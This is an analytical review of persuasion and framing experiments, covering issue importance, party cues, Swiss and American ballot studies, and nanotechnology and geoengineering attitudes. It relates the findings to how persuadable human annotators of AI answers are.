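In *Issue importance as a moderator of framing effects* (2009), Sophie Lecheler, Claes de Vreese and Rune Slothuus ran two experiments with 1,821 participants in all. Both used a news frame that stressed economic consequences. One applied it to care for the elderly, a welfare issue that people considered important, and the other to international trade, which mattered much less to them. The frame had no effect on opinions about elderly care but a large effect on opinions about trade.

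This is what the objection to minimal effects predicts, provided that people hold more considerations on subjects they find important.

In her doctoral thesis, *Framing politics*, Lecheler (2010) distinguishes two ways a frame can affect people's thinking. It can give them a new reason, which she calls a change in belief content, or make a reason they already had count for more, which she calls a change in belief importance. Suppose someone believes a trade agreement will cost jobs (value 20) and make goods cheaper (value 80). If both beliefs count equally, the person's opinion is 50. An article about prices might raise the weight of the second belief from 0.5 to 0.7, and the opinion becomes 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 80 = 62. The article might instead add a third belief, that local firms will export more (value 100). With three equal weights, the opinion becomes 66.7.

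In the importance experiments, people who cared more about the issue changed more by reweighing their reasons, while those who cared less changed more by adopting new ones. That makes sense if people who care about a subject already hold most of the available reasons, so a frame can only change how much weight they give each one.

But Lecheler reports that the trade frame worked "across the board", almost regardless of how important an individual found trade. This seems to conflict with the abstract of the 2009 article, which says that importance makes a difference at both the individual and the contextual level. Both can be true if personal importance mainly affected how the frame influenced people and only slightly affected how much.

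This result complicates the simplest explanation of the difference between the issues, which is that people resist frames on subjects they care about. Those who cared about trade mostly did not resist the trade frame. People therefore seem to have resisted the elderly care frame because of the issue's place in public life, which Lecheler calls contextual importance. This is close to salience, the amount of public attention an issue gets. On a high-salience issue, people have heard many arguments, often including the one in the experiment, and the parties have probably taken sides.

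The same distinction matters for annotators. Someone who rates answers about medicine may care a lot about medicine but never have seen the particular argument they are rating. If the trade result holds more widely, hiring people who already know the arguments would protect a company more than hiring people who care about the subject.

However, this evidence comes from only two issues. If framing effects differ between issues for many reasons unrelated to importance, the less important of two issues will show the larger effect half the time. The direction of the difference is therefore weak evidence by itself. A large gap is more convincing, but judging whether it is unusually large requires knowing how much effects normally vary between issues, and two issues are too few to show that. Having 1,821 participants makes the estimate for each issue more precise, but it doesn't help measure the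 variation between issues.

Another possible explanation is that the economic frame seemed irrelevant to elderly care. Economic consequences are central to most arguments about trade, but people thinking about elderly care may be more concerned with dignity or family duty. A frame about neglect in nursing homes might have worked. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need to test several frames on each issue, and ideally many issues.

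### A Swiss vote on deporting foreign criminals

In November 2010 Switzerland voted on a proposal to deport foreign residents automatically if they committed certain crimes. Unlike an obscure ballot measure, the proposal came from the main party on the right, the Swiss People's Party, which collected the signatures and paid for an expensive campaign that presented it as a matter of public safety. The Social Democrats, the main party on the left, opposed it as a violation of human rights. About four weeks before each vote, Swiss voters also receive an official leaflet with the main arguments on both sides. Turnout was 53 percent, compared with an average of 44 percent over the previous two decades, and 53 percent of voters approved the proposal.

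In *Reality Bites*, Bechtel, Hainmueller and colleagues (2015) ran a telephone experiment with 914 registered voters in the six days before this vote, randomly dividing them into seven groups. Two groups heard only an argument, either that the proposal would reduce crime and make the public safer or that it violated basic rights in the constitution and international law. Two heard only a party cue, either that the People's Party supported the proposal or that the Social Democrats opposed it. Two heard an argument with the matching cue, and the last group heard neither. Everyone then rated their support from 0 to 10 and said how they would vote.

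The table gives the difference in support between each group and the group that heard nothing. Support is rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

| Message | Effect on support | Effect on intention to vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| Argument in favor | 2 | 3 |
| Party cue in favor | 1 | 3 |
| Both in favor | 3 | 6 |
| Argument against | −2 | 0 |
| Party cue against | 0 | 3 |
| Both against | −1 | 3 |

None of these effects is distinguishable from zero. Bechtel and colleagues infer that arguments and party endorsements have limited influence on voters when an issue has been heavily debated. They contrast this with earlier framing research on issues people hardly knew.

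They describe the estimates as fairly precise, but the standard errors are large, at about 5 points for support and 7 for voting intention. Each 95 percent confidence interval therefore extends roughly 10 or 14 points to either side. Combining the groups gives a more precise test. Assuming all seven were about the same size, people who heard any message in favor ended up about 3 points more supportive than people who heard any message against, with an interval of roughly −3 to 9. For voting intention, the gap is about 2 points (−6 to 10).

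American campaigns on ballot measures moved votes by about 3 points on average. Two opposing messages of that strength would produce a gap of about 6 points, which is within both of these intervals. The Swiss experiment therefore makes very large effects unlikely, but it can't show that the deportation vote was harder to influence than the American measures. The Swiss messages were a brief part of a ten-minute telephone interview, whereas some American campaigns visited people several times.

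#### Party supporters

An average near zero could hide opposite reactions from the two parties' supporters, so Bechtel and colleagues looked separately at people who identified with each party. The next table averages the results for the three messages in each direction.

| Party identification | Average support with no message | Effect of messages in favor | Effect of messages against |
|---|---|---|---|
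| People's Party | 74 | 5 | −2 |
| Social Democrats | 47 | −9 | −11 |

Social Democrats became less supportive whichever side's message they heard. People's Party supporters seemed more likely to vote yes after most messages, including some that argued for voting no. Bechtel and colleagues conclude that any message about a contested issue reminds partisans of their loyalties and so pushes them toward their party's side. They also cite a study of two Pennsylvania statehouse elections in which a liberal group's endorsement of Democratic candidates reduced support for them among Republicans, though the effect was smaller among the politically aware.

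The Swiss evidence for this is weaker than the signs in the table suggest. Bechtel and colleagues compare all six groups of Social Democrats with the same control group of only about fifty people. If that group was unusually favorable to the proposal, every message would appear to have turned Social Democrats against it. This may have happened, because in the control group Social Democrats gave the proposal an average of 47, almost the same as all voters (48), although their party was leading the opposition. Combining the six messages gives an effect of about −10 points with a standard error of about 5, which is on the edge of statistical significance.

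The way supporters were counted may also have contributed. Respondents rated how strongly they identified with each party from 0 to 10, and anyone who answered 5 or more for a party counted as its supporter. Some people could therefore have counted as supporters of both parties.

Among Social Democrats, only the argument about human rights had a statistically significant effect, reducing their support by 13 points and their intention to vote yes by 19. But this argument came from their own side, so ordinary persuasion would explain the effect as well as loyalty would. Among People's Party supporters, too, support followed the normal pattern for persuasion, rising slightly after messages in favor and falling slightly after messages against. However, both kinds of message increased their intention to vote yes, by about 7 and 5 points.

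It is safer to say that the direction of the message made little difference to either group than to say that messages backfired.

#### Political knowledge

Bechtel and colleagues expected the messages to have more effect on people who knew less, because they would be hearing the arguments for the first time and find them harder to rebut. The researchers tested this knowledge by asking respondents to name the Swiss president and give the number of signatures needed to call such a vote. About half answered both correctly.

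The results only partly match the prediction. Among all voters, some messages moved the less knowledgeable half toward voting yes, and none affected the more knowledgeable half. Among People's Party supporters, the combined message in favor also worked better on people with less knowledge. Among Social Democrats, however, the more knowledgeable reacted more. Bechtel and colleagues suggest that these people were better able to see immigration as an issue that defined their party against the right. But splitting party supporters into seven groups and then again by knowledge leaves around 25 people in each cell, so a single unusual group could have a large influence.

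A general quiz, with questions such as the president's name, may also be a poor measure of how many considerations people hold about deportation. The issue had been in the news for years, so even those who fail the quiz will have heard the main arguments.

Bechtel and colleagues give two possible reasons for the lack of an average effect. Voters may have already changed their minds earlier in the campaign, so the experiment's messages had no further effect (pretreatment). Or they may have held stable views on immigration all along, which no campaign would have changed. Bechtel and colleagues favor the second explanation, but one survey in the final week cannot distinguish the two. An identical survey a year earlier could have helped, because pretreatment would be the better explanation if the messages had worked then.

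Pretreatment protects people only against arguments they have already heard, whereas stable views would also protect them against new ones. This difference matters for annotators because a language model could present them with a new argument.

### The same policy with different party cues

Deportation and trade differ in almost every way, but several American experiments kept the policy the same and varied only what people learned about the parties. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, summarize four studies before repeating them with language models, and three of these concern party cues. Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2014) asked about an energy law. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) asked about drilling for oil and about the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children. Mullinix (2016) asked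 about a tax cut and an education bill called the Student Success Act.

| Experiment | Participants | Groups | What differed between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolsen, Druckman and Cook | 1,070 | 15 | Which parties backed the law; what people expected to have to justify |
| Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus | 1,292 | 26 | Strength of the arguments on each side; party cues |
| Mullinix | 3,857 | 20 | Which party backed the policy; how divided the parties were; whether the policy would affect the participant |

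#### Thinking as a partisan

In the energy experiment, some people learned that their own party backed the law, some that the other party did, and some that both did, strongly or weakly. The rest were not told of any endorsement. Separately, the researchers told one group that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, asked another to justify their opinion of the law, and gave a third no such instruction.

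People who expected to defend their party affiliation agreed with their party more than people in the control group did. Being asked to justify an opinion made no difference. The power of a party cue therefore depends partly on whether people are thinking of themselves as party members at the time. This supports Nickerson and Rogers' warning that research done when party identities are dormant will exaggerate what campaigns can do. Nothing about rating database answers brings party loyalty to mind, however, so annotators may ordinarily work under the conditions that exaggerate persuasion in election research. Asking them to write a justification may also be a weaker remedy than one would hope, although the people in this experiment were giving an opinion about a law rather than looking for an error.

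#### Polarized parties and the quality of arguments

Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus varied the arguments as well as the party cues. Everyone except the control groups read arguments for and against either drilling or the DREAM Act. Each side's arguments were either strong or weak, giving four combinations. Each combination came in three versions: one didn't mention the parties, one described their positions as not polarized, and one described them as polarized. About 200 people saw each of these three versions for each policy. They rated their support for the policy and the strength of the arguments, both on seven-point scales.

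Participants' opinions and their ratings of the arguments moved toward their own party only when they read that the parties were polarized. Learning where each party stood did not have this effect on its own.

That is a problem for the idea that any party label is enough to stop people weighing arguments. In a modern American general election, everyone knows the parties are far apart, so the label on the ballot is effectively a polarized cue. On many ballot measures, a voter may know which party prefers which side without seeing the measure as a fight between them. The experiment suggests that such a voter would still be open to argument. This distinction would also explain why voters who knew the parties' positions tended to vote strongly along party lines in Canada's 1988 election, where the parties fought hard over the free trade agreement. It does not explain the large effect in Ohio's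 2011 referendum on collective bargaining, where the parties were also in open conflict.

The ratings of the arguments suggest that a party cue can also reduce persuasion by making an argument seem weaker. In the earlier example of a party cue worth twenty considerations, a favorable message worth two shifted opinion by 7 points. If the cue also made the message seem half as strong, the message would count as only one consideration, and opinion would rise from 8.3 to 12, a shift of 3.7 points. The weights are invented, but they show how a cue that changes people's judgment of an argument could have more effect than one that merely competes with it.

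The evidence that polarized cues matter more than milder ones is stronger than the evidence that milder ones have no effect. Each of the 26 groups had only 44 to 56 people, including supporters of both parties, and a modest effect from a milder cue would often go undetected in groups this small.

#### Personal importance as an experimental condition

Mullinix's experiment separates an issue's importance from the issue itself. Lecheler, de Vreese and Slothuus could not do this because they compared two different issues, elderly care and trade. Mullinix told some participants that a tax or education proposal would affect them directly, and told others that it would not. He also varied whether polarization was high or low and whether the party endorsements were traditional, with each party taking the side people would expect, or reversed, with each taking the other's side.

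Reversing the endorsements helps show whether respondents are following their party or judging the policy. A Republican who supports a tax cut after hearing that Republicans back it may be following the party or may like tax cuts. If respondents instead hear that Democrats back it, a Republican who follows the party should become less supportive, while one who likes tax cuts should not.

Party endorsements, polarization and personal importance all affected people's support for the policies and how strong they found the arguments. Mullinix randomly varied personal importance for the same policy, so its effect can't be due only to some issues having been debated more widely. But telling people that a bill will affect them may make them read more carefully without giving them the additional reasons or firmer opinions that can come from years of caring about an issue. The experiment therefore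 tests the effect of having something at stake more than the effect of attitude strength, which is how resistant an established opinion is to change.

In Mullinix's experiment, everyone who gave an opinion on the same policy read the same arguments. Even so, Pate and colleagues found that groups that favored a policy more almost always rated the arguments for it as stronger relative to those against. They ranked Mullinix's 20 groups by support and by relative argument strength, and the two rankings agreed on about 95 percent of the 190 pairs of groups. This gives a Kendall's tau (the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree) of 0.904.

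Part of that agreement could come from comparing the tax groups with the education groups, which read different arguments. But even if the rankings agreed on all 100 of those pairs, tau among the other 90 pairs, each comparing two groups on the same policy, would have to be about 0.8 to produce the overall figure. So the link between opinions and judgments of strength remains even among groups that read identical arguments.

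Some of this is probably chance, since a group that happens to include more supporters of a tax cut will both favor it more and think better of the arguments for it. But chance cannot account for the effects of the cues on ratings of the arguments, because Mullinix assigned the cues at random. People judge an argument partly by the position they already hold. An annotator's rating of an answer as well argued may likewise reflect agreement as much as quality, and a reward model trained on such ratings cannot separate the two.

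#### Whether language models could stand in for participants

Each of these experiments covers one or two policies. Testing importance and party cues on hundreds of issues would require a great many participants, so simulating them with language models is appealing. Pate and colleagues tested this approach by giving ten models the same materials as the participants in the four studies. The models generated 3,574 responses, in proportion to the sizes of the original groups.

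The models did not reproduce the human results. For opinions in the experiment on polarized parties, correlations with the human groups ranged from −0.26 to 0.31 among the models that answered often enough to be counted. For Mullinix's experiment, they ranged from −0.02 to 0.22. Only three of the ten models gave enough answers in all four studies, and refusals depended on the prompt's content. Neither asking models to explain their reasoning nor giving them demographic profiles helped, though Pate and colleagues tried the profiles in only one study.

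The models were mostly small and some date from 2024, so stronger ones might do better. But they failed to reproduce how opinions change when the party cue changes, which such a simulation would need to get right. For now, comparisons across many issues have to come from experiments on people.

### Knowledge, time and competing frames

Lecheler's thesis includes three more framing experiments that give little support to the idea that people who know less are always easier to influence. In the first, a news frame changed both the content of people's beliefs and the weight they gave them, with content mattering more. Participants with more political knowledge changed more in both ways, which fits the reception part of McGuire's account.

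The second experiment measured opinions immediately and again after one day, one week and two weeks. Knowledge made no difference to the immediate effect, but the effect lasted best among people with moderate knowledge, who are also the most persuadable group in McGuire's account. Given these results and the mixed Swiss ones, general political knowledge is a poor predictor of who will be persuaded. None of these experiments measured how many considerations people already held on the specific question, so they do not directly contradict the averaging model.

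Lecheler was surprised by how slowly the effect faded. In the Texas governor's race, by contrast, the effect of television advertising disappeared within a week. The experiments differ in too many respects to say why one effect lasted longer, but a frame may last longer when it gives people a new reason than when it briefly reminds them of an old one. Another possible explanation is that Texans kept hearing about the race from other sources, while nobody was campaigning on the issue in Lecheler's experiment.

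In the last experiment, participants saw a second frame 15 minutes, one day, one week or two weeks after the first. Repeating the same frame mostly made its effect more stable rather than larger, although it could strengthen the effect if the repetition came soon enough. The averaging model implies roughly this result for a message that repeats reasons people already have in mind.

When the second frame opposed the first, the second usually had more influence. In one scenario, this happened only if more than a week had passed. People with more knowledge were less affected by the order when the delay was short, perhaps because they still remembered the first frame and could compare it with the second.

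The simple averaging formula does not predict this. If a person gives equal weight to every consideration they have heard, it makes no difference which side spoke last. Order can matter only if some considerations no longer come to mind, as Zaller and Feldman's theory allows. Suppose someone with four considerations averaging 50 hears two reasons in favor and, a week later, two against. Their opinion is 50 if all eight come to mind, but 33.3 if the two favorable reasons no longer do.

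Hearing both sides therefore protects people best when they can consider both at the same time. An annotator comparing two answers on one screen is well placed to do this, but one who scores a long series of single answers may approve a mistaken argument and see the rebuttal hours later, or never.

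## First opinions about new technologies

Persuasion experiments about new technologies most closely resemble the situation of an annotator who reads one argument on an unfamiliar subject and hears no reply. Most participants know almost nothing about the technology, the parties have usually taken no position on it, and the experiment's message may be the first they have seen about it. The match is imperfect because support for a technology depends partly on values, whereas a technical answer is usually right or wrong. But if people are easy to persuade whenever they lack knowledge, party cues and counterarguments, the effects in these experiments should be large.

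### Arguments with and without facts

In 2011 the political scientists James Druckman and Toby Bolsen published experiments on genetically modified food and on carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that might improve solar panels. Participants read a frame in favor of the technology, a frame against it, or some mixture. For nanotubes, the favorable frame was about energy costs and supply, and the unfavorable one was about unknown health effects. Some participants read only the frame. Others also read a supporting research finding, such as that nanotubes would double the efficiency of solar cells, or that mice injected with large amounts of nanotubes had reacted to them as they do to asbestos.

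Adding a fact to a frame did little to make the frame more persuasive. Factual knowledge also influenced people's opinions no more than background factors such as their values did.

The averaging model can explain this. A study of mice gives someone a better reason to worry about health but doesn't add a separate worry, so the number of considerations (m) stays the same. The study should give that worry more weight only if people find a claim with evidence more credible than one without, and these participants mostly did not. A small benefit from evidence remains possible, since showing that two messages work equally well requires far more participants than showing that either works at all.

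Druckman and Bolsen also gave people more information after they had formed an opinion. People with a clear opinion interpreted the new information as supporting it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Supporters rated favorable arguments higher than opponents did, and unfavorable ones lower. If a first message can create an opinion, it may also affect how people judge the next message. But people's first opinions came partly from their own values, so the first message does not fully explain the bias in how they judged later information.

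An analogy can change opinions without adding facts about risks or costs. In *Naturalness catalyzes public support for carbon dioxide removal and low-carbon energy technologies*, Gonzalez-Coffin, Attari and colleagues (2026) compared some technologies to natural things for one group of Americans and to artificial things for another. People who read the natural analogies supported the technologies more and thought them less risky. The effect was especially large among people who dislike tampering with nature, and it did not depend on political ideology.

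Such analogies don't always work. *Public Response to Solar Geoengineering* (Bolsen, Palm and Luke, 2023) reviews earlier research on cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. British respondents liked the idea more when researchers compared it to a volcanic eruption, but in an American experiment, describing it as natural or unnatural didn't affect support for research on it.

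### Nanotechnology and cultural values

The best-known evidence that people are not open to every argument about an unfamiliar topic comes from the legal scholar Dan Kahan. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) reports a December 2006 survey of about 1,850 Americans on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms. About 1,500 of them read only a two-sentence definition. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as stronger materials and new medical treatments, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then said whether the benefits or the risks would be greater.

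In the group that read only the definition, 53 percent had heard nothing about nanotechnology and 28 percent had heard just a little. Yet 89 percent gave an opinion, even though the instructions were to skip any question they were unsure about. Fifty-three percent said the benefits would outweigh the risks, and 36 percent said the reverse.

Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, take this as a sign that people react quickly and emotionally. Whether nanotechnology made people feel good or bad was the strongest predictor of their answers, about twice as strong as how much they had heard of it. However, feeling good about a technology is almost the same answer as expecting it to do more good than harm, so the correlation doesn't show that the feeling came first. Converse would have suspected that many of the 89 percent were choosing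 more or less at random.

#### What two balanced paragraphs did

The two paragraphs had no effect on the average rating, which was 2.66 without them and 2.65 with them on a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

But the average hides differences between groups. Kahan and colleagues had measured people's cultural values with 30 questions. Individualists want government to leave people and markets alone, while communitarians put the group first. Hierarchs accept differences of rank and authority, while egalitarians want them reduced. The table shows the differences between groups on the four-point scale. A positive number means that the group named first was more favorable to nanotechnology.

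| Groups compared | Gap with definition only | Gap with both paragraphs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualists and communitarians | −0.08 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Hierarchs and egalitarians | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Conservatives and liberals | −0.12 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Republicans and Democrats | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
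| White and Black respondents | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.39 |

People with opposite values gave nearly the same answers when they had only the definition. Once they had read the paragraphs, they divided along the same lines as in disputes over nuclear power and climate change. People therefore seem to have needed some information before their values affected their answers. This fits Zaller's argument that people resist a message only if they know enough to see how it bears on their loyalties, though here two paragraphs gave them enough information.

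Kahan and colleagues overstate their results when they describe them as strong confirmation of their theory. The largest cultural change, 0.32, is about a tenth of the scale's width. Even with the one-sided tests they used, which are easier to pass, the change in the gap between hierarchs and egalitarians is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the change between Republicans and Democrats is not significant. Most of the cultural effect seems to come from individualism, since hierarchical and egalitarian communitarians became less favorable by the same amount (0.16). The gap between white and Black respondents grew more than any of the cultural gaps, which Kahan and colleagues attribute to the link between race and cultural values.

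#### Why this complicates the claim

In the averaging model, a balanced message should draw everyone toward the middle. Someone with no prior considerations who takes in two reasons for a technology and two against, all of equal weight, ends up at 50. People split only if they weigh the same reasons differently. An individualist who gives the favorable reasons one and a half times the weight of the others ends up at 60, and a communitarian who does the opposite ends up at 40. Neither had an opinion beforehand, and their average change is zero.

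A small n is therefore not enough to make someone easy to persuade. Someone with no opinion about nanotechnology can still have firm views about business and regulation, and those views determine which arguments about nanotechnology they find convincing.

However, everyone in the experiment who read an argument read both sides, so this evidence doesn't show how people respond to a one-sided message. Suppose, using the same invented weights, that each person already holds two considerations averaging 50 and then hears two reasons in favor and none against. The individualist moves up 30 points and the communitarian 25. Their values affect how far they move, but both move toward the message. Kahan and colleagues showed that balanced information can divide people who know little, but one-sided information could still persuade most of them.

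They also did not test whether people who know little are easier to persuade than people who know more. Their tables show that the average barely changed among people unfamiliar with the technology and fell by 0.12 among those familiar with it, but they do not show whether values divided one group more than the other.

Among people who read only a definition of nanotechnology, 81 percent of those who had heard "some" or "a lot" about it thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47 percent of the rest. The familiar group was also less worried about mad cow disease, the internet and gay marriage, which knowing about nanotechnology can hardly explain. More probably, people who worry less about such things are also more likely to read about new technology, so the gap is not good evidence that learning about nanotechnology makes people like it. The same problem affects any study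 that sorts people by how much they already know instead of randomly choosing who is given the information.

#### Messengers and applications

Kahan and Rejeski summarize two further experiments in which values affected persuasion. In one, the researchers attributed arguments about nanotechnology to fictional experts. People tended to adopt the view of the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whichever side that expert took. When such experts appeared on both sides, people with different values moved closer together. People can therefore use an expert's apparent values, like a party label, as a substitute for weighing an argument, even on a subject with no party positions.

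The other experiment varied which use of nanotechnology people had in mind. Thinking about consumer goods made individualists more favorable to the technology and egalitarians and communitarians less so, while thinking about pollution monitoring had the opposite effect. Presenting nanotechnology as protection against arsenic in water or biological attack made people see the technology itself as riskier, apparently because their anxiety about those dangers spread to it. Messages may thus easily change the opinions of people who know little about a technology, but even a sympathetic campaigner can't be sure in which direction.

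### AI and the environment

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested one-sided messages more recently in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They gave 2,142 Americans either no message or a short text about AI's effect on the environment. The positive text described energy savings, mainly in buildings, and the negative one described AI's own electricity use and emissions. Half of each kind came from a scientist and half from a journalist.

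The effects in the table are in points on scales from −100 to 100. Halving them makes them comparable with effects on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI is good for the environment | 20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for more environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | 5.4 |
| Support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling | 15.4 | −6.3 |
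| Preference for an AI thermostat over a traditional one | 11.2 | 2.3 |

The effects on belief are among the largest in any of these experiments, at about 10 and 15 points on a 100-point scale. The effects on opinions about regulation are only 2 or 3 points, and the positive text's effect is not clearly different from zero. One explanation is that most people were new to the question of whether AI helps the environment but familiar with the question of whether government should regulate companies. A message can greatly change someone's view of the facts but hardly affect a policy opinion that rests on many other considerations.

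Part of the contrast comes from the texts, though. They were about AI's environmental impact, so people who had just read one were likely to repeat its conclusion when asked about that impact. The subsidy question shows the same thing on a smaller scale. It concerned energy in buildings, which was also the subject of the positive text, and that text had a much larger effect on the answers than the other text did. For annotators, the effect on belief may be more relevant, since they too judge the claim they have just read.

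The message had almost the same effect whether a scientist or a journalist delivered it. Kahan's fictional experts, by contrast, had visible values, so perhaps people respond less to a source's expertise than to whose side it seems to be on.

Brodeur and colleagues also asked people how well informed they felt about AI and the environment. Every version of the message lowered these ratings by about 4 to 5 points out of 100. Because people answered after reading the message, the ratings don't measure prior knowledge and can't show whether uninformed people were easier to persuade. They do show that people can change their minds substantially while feeling that they know less than they thought.

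*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) addresses familiarity more directly. About 2,000 people saw search results on genetically modified food, raw milk, water fluoridation or artificial sweeteners, some with an AI-generated summary. The summaries influenced attitudes, intended behavior and support for policies, especially among people less familiar with the topic. This fits the claim that people are easier to persuade on unfamiliar questions. But familiarity was not randomly assigned here either, and people who follow a topic closely differ from others in more than knowledge. The summaries also had more influence on people who trusted AI more, which suggests that some people accepted the summary because of its source.

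### Whether the first message has a lasting advantage

In Lecheler's experiments on repeated news frames, the second of two opposing frames usually had more influence. If people interpret later information in light of their first opinion, we would expect whoever speaks first to have the advantage instead.

Both findings can be right. Suppose someone with no prior considerations hears two reasons for a technology and later two against it. If all four count equally, the person's opinion ends at 50 out of 100. If enthusiasm from the first message halves the weight of the opposing reasons, opinion ends at 66.7, and the first message has more influence. If the person has instead forgotten one of the favorable reasons, opinion ends at 33.3, and the second message has more influence. If both happen, opinion ends at 50 again. So a first message has an advantage only if the opinion it creates lasts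 after people forget its reasons, or affects them more than the forgetting does. That may be why Druckman and Bolsen found biased reading among people with clear first opinions, while people whom news frames left with only a weak impression were swayed by whatever came next.

#### How long first opinions last

Bolsen and colleagues tested whether first opinions persist about a kind of solar geoengineering that would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The American public is almost completely unaware of it. They took positive and negative frames from 71 American news articles published between 2014 and 2022, gave people various combinations of them, and surveyed the same people again about five days later. They conclude that the frames had a powerful and durable effect on beliefs and general support.

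Five days is a short test of whether an opinion lasts. The television advertising in the Texas governor's race lost its effect within a week, so an opinion still held after five days could disappear soon afterwards.

Studies of conversations with AI about ordinary political issues have followed participants for longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after one month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 when researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later. Effects on opinions about an unfamiliar technology might last longer, because people rarely hear more about it, or fade sooner, because they have no reason to think about it again. Finding out would require a follow-up of similar length on a subject that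 was new to the participants.

#### Later messages

An opposing message may undo even a lasting opinion. Bolsen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which learning that scientists agreed on the value of geoengineering research raised support for it. The gain disappeared when people also read about the risks. People will often hear about the risks first, since 87 percent of the 71 news articles discussed them.

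Going first can also help by preparing people for later messages. *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen and Druckman, 2015) examined carbon nanotubes and hydraulic fracturing, a method of extracting oil and gas. Warning people beforehand about attempts to politicize the science weakened the effect of those attempts and made information about scientific agreement more persuasive. This finding supports giving an early warning, but it doesn't show that an early argument about the technology itself has the same advantage.

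### How soon an unfamiliar issue becomes entrenched

Kahan and colleagues warned that nanotechnology could become as divisive as nuclear power. Nanotechnology has not become a regular dispute between the American parties, so a split in a survey experiment does not always lead to a political one.

Solar geoengineering was also not yet a partisan issue when Koski and Manson (2026), in *Not Yet Partisan*, surveyed 3,210 American adults in 2022. After reading about its possible risks and benefits, Republicans and Democrats differed little and inconsistently in their opinions of it, though they divided sharply over carbon taxes. Cultural values predicted opinion on geoengineering better than party did, as Kahan's theory would suggest, but the pattern differed from the one he found for nanotechnology. Egalitarians were more supportive of research into this risky new technology, and individualists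 were more likely to want it never used. Perhaps egalitarians were thinking mainly of the danger from climate change. People who have no opinion may well form one from their values, but it's hard to predict which opinion until they have decided what the technology is about.

Party cues can influence opinions about a new technology as soon as someone provides them. Magistro, Debnath and colleagues (2025), in *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, ran a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a message to see which of them matter. The 2,123 voters read messages from sources in different parties that presented geoengineering as an addition to cutting emissions, a replacement for cutting them, or a temptation to stop cutting them. Both Democrats and Republicans trusted the source more and supported geoengineering more when the source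 belonged to their own party, and this outweighed any effect of the framing. People's policy preferences still remained consistent with their ideology.

Few voters knew much about geoengineering, but the arguments still mattered less than who was making them, which suggests that unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain how easily people are persuaded. This doesn't show that their opinions had become entrenched, because entrenched opinions resist new messages and these voters were following the latest one. To observe entrenchment, researchers would have to give people a party cue, wait, and then test whether a good argument from the other side still persuaded them.

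Learning more about a technology may not make opinions divide along ideological lines any faster. *Political ideology and views toward solar geoengineering in the United States* (2025), from the same research group, used surveys and found that ideology had less influence on people who were more familiar with the technology, according to the Centre for Climate Repair's *Political ideology and geoengineering*. That appears to contradict the nanotechnology experiment, in which information increased ideological differences. But the geoengineering surveys compared people who already differed in familiarity, and people who seek out a subject early may already be less ideological. In the nanotechnology experiment, Kahan and colleagues assigned the information at random, so their result is the better guide to how people respond when they first learn about a technology, at least in the next few minutes.

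Neither result shows how long a question takes to become partisan. If the timing depends mainly on when politicians take sides, a technology can stay unfamiliar and open to argument for decades and then become partisan within weeks. A question about why a database query runs slowly would probably never become partisan, but one about the safety of geoengineering could do so between two batches of annotation.

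## Evidence that persuasion is much the same across issues

Most of the experiments described so far tested only a few issues, which researchers often chose because they expected to find a difference. Some political scientists suspect that many of the reported differences come from testing a few issues chosen this way. When they repeat one experiment many times with different messages and audiences, almost everyone's views change by a similar small amount. If the same were true across topics, an annotator would be about as easy to persuade about abortion as about a slow database query.

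### Forty-nine presidential advertisements

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and Election Day, they drew a new national sample and randomly chose who saw one or two campaign advertisements and who saw a car insurance advertisement. Everyone then rated the candidates and said how they would vote. This gave 59 comparisons with the same design and questions, so differences between the results can't come from differences in method.

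On average, an advertisement moved ratings of the candidate it was about in the direction its makers wanted by 0.05 on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The average effect on votes was 0.7 percentage points, which is not distinguishable from zero. The true effects seemed to vary little between experiments. Their estimated standard deviation, a measure of spread, was about 1.8 points for ratings and 2 percentage points for votes.

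Coppock, Hill and Vavreck then looked for circumstances in which advertisements work better. The table shows their main comparisons, converted to points out of 100, with standard errors in brackets. A positive number means advertisements worked better in the circumstance named first.

| Comparison | Difference in effect on ratings | Difference in effect on votes |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.9 (0.9) | 1.1 (1.0) |
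| Independents and Republicans | 0.6 (1.3) | 0.9 (2.0) |
| Battleground states and other states | 0.0 (0.8) | −1.7 (1.0) |
| General election and primaries | 3.1 (1.7) | Not tested |
| Each month later in the campaign | −0.6 (0.4) | −0.9 (0.4) |
| Attacks and positive advertisements | −0.4 (1.2) | 2.8 (1.6) |

The results for ratings fit poorly with two of the explanations of minimal effects. If party labels stop people from being persuaded, advertisements should work better in primaries. They seemed to work slightly better in the general election, though that may be chance. If saturation is responsible, advertisements should work worse in battleground states, where people see far more political advertising, but the effect on ratings was the same there as elsewhere.

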